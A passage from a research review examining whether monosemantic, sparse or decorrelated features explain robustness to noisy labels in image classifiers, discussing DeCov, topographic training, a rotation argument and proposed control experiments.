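The results resemble those for NCL. Accuracy on clean data hardly changed, and the sparse network did better with wrong labels and noisy images. Its confidence also matched its accuracy more closely, with an average gap of 7.5% instead of 8.4%. Li and colleagues did not readjust the training settings for the sparse network. They cite a 2019 study by Ahmad and Scheinkman, which found that sparse activations make convolutional networks more robust to changed inputs.

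When 80% of labels were replaced, the standard network's accuracy on new images began to fall after about 45,000 training steps, while the sparse network's accuracy kept rising. Stopping the standard network earlier would therefore have removed some of the difference. This fits the view that sparsity works as a regularizer.

The sparse network recovered less of the loss from wrong labels than NCL did, so sparsity of this kind may not explain the whole NCL gain. But the two experiments are hard to compare, because Li and colleagues trained the entire network on the wrong labels, while the NCL features came from pretraining without labels. Li and colleagues also did not measure whether their sparse neurons were more monosemantic. They may have been, since the paper mentions a 2022 study of language models in which enforcing sparser activations raised the share of interpretable neurons. The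 results therefore show that training for sparsity alone can make a network more robust, but they do not rule out a contribution from monosemanticity.

Sparsity also does not help in every setting, as the mixed results of the L1 penalty in preference training showed.

### Decorrelation and overfitting

Researchers used decorrelation as a regularizer long before they connected it with monosemanticity. In *Reducing Overfitting in Deep Networks by Decorrelating Representations*, Cogswell, Ahmed and colleagues (2015) noticed that networks which overfit less also have units that are less correlated, and they tested whether reducing the correlation directly would help. Their penalty, DeCov, is half the sum of the squared covariances between all pairs of different units in a layer. DeCov clearly decorrelates units, because it compares them across a batch of images. It is less clear what the penalty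 of Yan and colleagues decorrelates.

The researchers trained a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and tuned the strength of its weight decay (also called an L2 penalty). The "gap" is training accuracy minus test accuracy, a measure of overfitting.

| Regularizer | CIFAR-10 test accuracy | Gap | CIFAR-100 test accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.2 | 24.8 | 38.5 | 61.3 |
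| Tuned weight decay | 75.3 | 24.7 | | |
| Dropout | 77.5 | 21.7 | 43.6 | 43.8 |
| DeCov | 79.7 | 9.1 | 40.3 | 37.6 |
| DeCov and dropout | 79.8 | 8.0 | 45.1 | 27.4 |

On CIFAR-10, DeCov raised test accuracy by 4.5 points and cut the gap between training and test accuracy by almost two-thirds. The accuracies are averages of four runs, with standard deviations below 0.3 points. On CIFAR-100, dropout did better than DeCov, and combining the two worked best. Tuned weight decay barely helped, so regularizers are not interchangeable. So even if a stronger L2 penalty on the ordinary features failed to match NCL, that alone would not prove that monosemanticity was responsible for NCL's gains.

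Cogswell and colleagues also tested the DeCov penalty on training data with a misleading pattern. Each image showed two handwritten digits side by side, and whenever the left digit was between 0 and 4, the right one was between 5 and 9. In the test images, the two digits were independent. DeCov raised accuracy from 97.9% to 98.7% for the left digit and from 96.8% to 98.0% for the right. The penalty improved robustness to this change in the data without requiring units to respond to single digits.

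A version of the rotation argument suggests that low correlation was not itself the cause of the gain on CIFAR-10. The 64 penalized units feed directly into the final linear classifier, with no ReLU in between. A rotation could therefore have removed the correlations between these units, and the classifier could have reversed it, leaving every prediction unchanged. Since test accuracy did change, training must have reduced the penalty in some other way. It may have shrunk the activations, since halving all of them divides the penalty by 16. The units could also still be polysemantic, because two uncorrelated neurons can each respond to the same two concepts.

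When Cogswell and colleagues added DeCov, a decorrelation penalty, to the fine-tuning of networks pretrained with dropout, accuracy stayed the same or fell slightly. They suggest that the penalty may conflict with what the network had learned with dropout. Yan and colleagues later reported gains from fine-tuning with a different decorrelation penalty, but they used language models and preference data, so neither result shows whether decorrelation helps fine-tuning in general.

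### The units behind correct answers

The best evidence that monosemanticity itself causes the gains comes from comparing images within one classifier. In Zhang and colleagues' classifier, with 90% wrong labels, the most active units were more consistent for images it classified correctly (22.5% on ImageNet-100) than for those it got wrong (16.3%). One would expect this difference if monosemantic units help a classifier withstand wrong labels.

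The rotation argument shows why the correlation between consistent units and correct classification need not be causal. Rotating the features and the classifier's weights together leaves every score unchanged, so the classifier gets exactly the same images right. But the most active units are now mixtures with a consistency close to chance, and the difference in consistency between correctly and incorrectly classified images largely disappears. The classifier therefore did not need consistent units to classify those images correctly.

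The most active unit may also have little influence on the answer. A unit's contribution to a class score is its activation multiplied by its weight, so a unit with an activation of 3 and a weight of 0.1 contributes 0.3, while one with an activation of 1 and a weight of 2 contributes 2. Measuring consistency for the units with the largest contributions would be more relevant.

Some classes, such as boathouses, may be easier to recognize than others, which could produce both consistent units and correct answers. Comparing correctly and incorrectly classified images of the same class would control for differences between classes, but a typical photograph of a boathouse would still be easier than an unusual one.

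Researchers could get causal evidence by switching off highly consistent units in one test and, in another, less consistent units that are equally active and have equally large weights. If the classifier relies on monosemantic units, the first test should lower accuracy more. Earlier tests by Morcos and colleagues do not settle this, because they used networks trained with correct labels and did not match the units in this way.

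A change in training can also reorganize a network without making its units more monosemantic. In *Topographic Training Concentrates Causal Circuits Without Improving Neuron Monosemanticity*, Ranka, Pandere and D'souza (2026) arranged the units of an image transformer on a grid and penalized differences between the weights of neighbouring units. They trained networks on ImageNet-100 at three penalty strengths, with three random seeds for each.

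For each of 20 classes, they found the 16 units most active on images of that class. They copied these units' values from an image of the class into the network while it processed an image of another class, and measured how much the class score changed. They divided this change by the effect of copying 16 random units.

| Penalty strength | Effect relative to random units | Monosemanticity of neurons | Accuracy |
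|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.68 | 0.234 | 61.2% |
| 0.1 | 2.27 | 0.235 | 61.4% |
| 1 | 2.79 | 0.236 | 59.6% |

The monosemanticity score is 0 if a neuron is equally active for all classes and 1 if it responds to only one. The score barely changed, while the influence of the 16 units on the class scores, relative to random units, grew by two-thirds. A score for single neurons can therefore miss changes in how groups of neurons work together. NCL might likewise change how a network is organized in ways that semantic consistency does not capture, and those changes might matter more for accuracy.

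The evidence is preliminary. The increase in influence is not statistically significant when each training run contributes one average (p = 0.082). It becomes highly significant when Ranka and colleagues treat all 60 combinations of class and run as separate data points, but the 20 classes in one network are not independent. They also report that an SAE needs 11% fewer active latents at the highest penalty strength, but this is hard to interpret because they describe an SAE that keeps 32 latents active and then give averages above 1,100. They did not test robustness to wrong labels or changed images, and their strongest penalty lowered clean accuracy.

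### Controls that would decide the question

The easiest control would be to multiply the NCL features by a random rotation matrix, confirm that semantic consistency has fallen to about 1%, and train the same probe on noisy labels again. If accuracy stays the same, the gain does not require monosemantic units. If accuracy falls, something in the training procedure depends on single units, and the size of the drop measures how much that dependence matters.

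They should then repeat the comparison with a method that can exploit monosemantic units, such as an L1 penalty or the product weights of Ghosh and colleagues. The original and rotated features have the same geometry, so higher accuracy on the original ones would be direct evidence that aligning concepts with units helps. They could also rotate the ordinary features to make their units as selective as possible, which would raise monosemanticity without changing the geometry.

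Random sparse codes would test whether sparsity alone is enough to produce the gains. Researchers could multiply the ordinary features by a random 2,048 by 2,048 matrix, keep the 256 largest values for each image and set the rest to zero. Images with similar features would tend to get similar codes, so a classifier could still learn from them, but the units would not have been trained to match concepts. The codes would have the same number of dimensions and active units as the SAE latents, and researchers could rescale them to the same average length. If the codes protected against wrong labels as well as the SAE latents do, that protection would not require learned meanings. Some random units may favour certain classes by chance, so researchers would also need to measure the units' semantic consistency.

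The last control is to tune the L2 penalty, learning rate and number of training passes separately for each set of features, because a shared setting may happen to suit NCL features and let ordinary ones overfit. The tuning can use noisy labels, since under symmetric noise the most accurate classifier also matches the most noisy labels on average, but it requires many held-out images. With 100 classes and 90% wrong labels, a classifier that is 5 points more accurate matches only about 0.45 points more of the noisy labels. For a classifier with 45% accuracy, the standard error of this match rate is 0.31 points with 5,000 held-out images and 0.15 points with 20,000.

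Rotation is not a clean test for fine-tuning, so researchers could instead compare the non-negative version with standard fine-tuning under dropout, DeCov or early stopping, each adjusted to reach the same training accuracy. The controls for linear probes don't require pretraining another image network, so a group with the published code could run them on the existing features.
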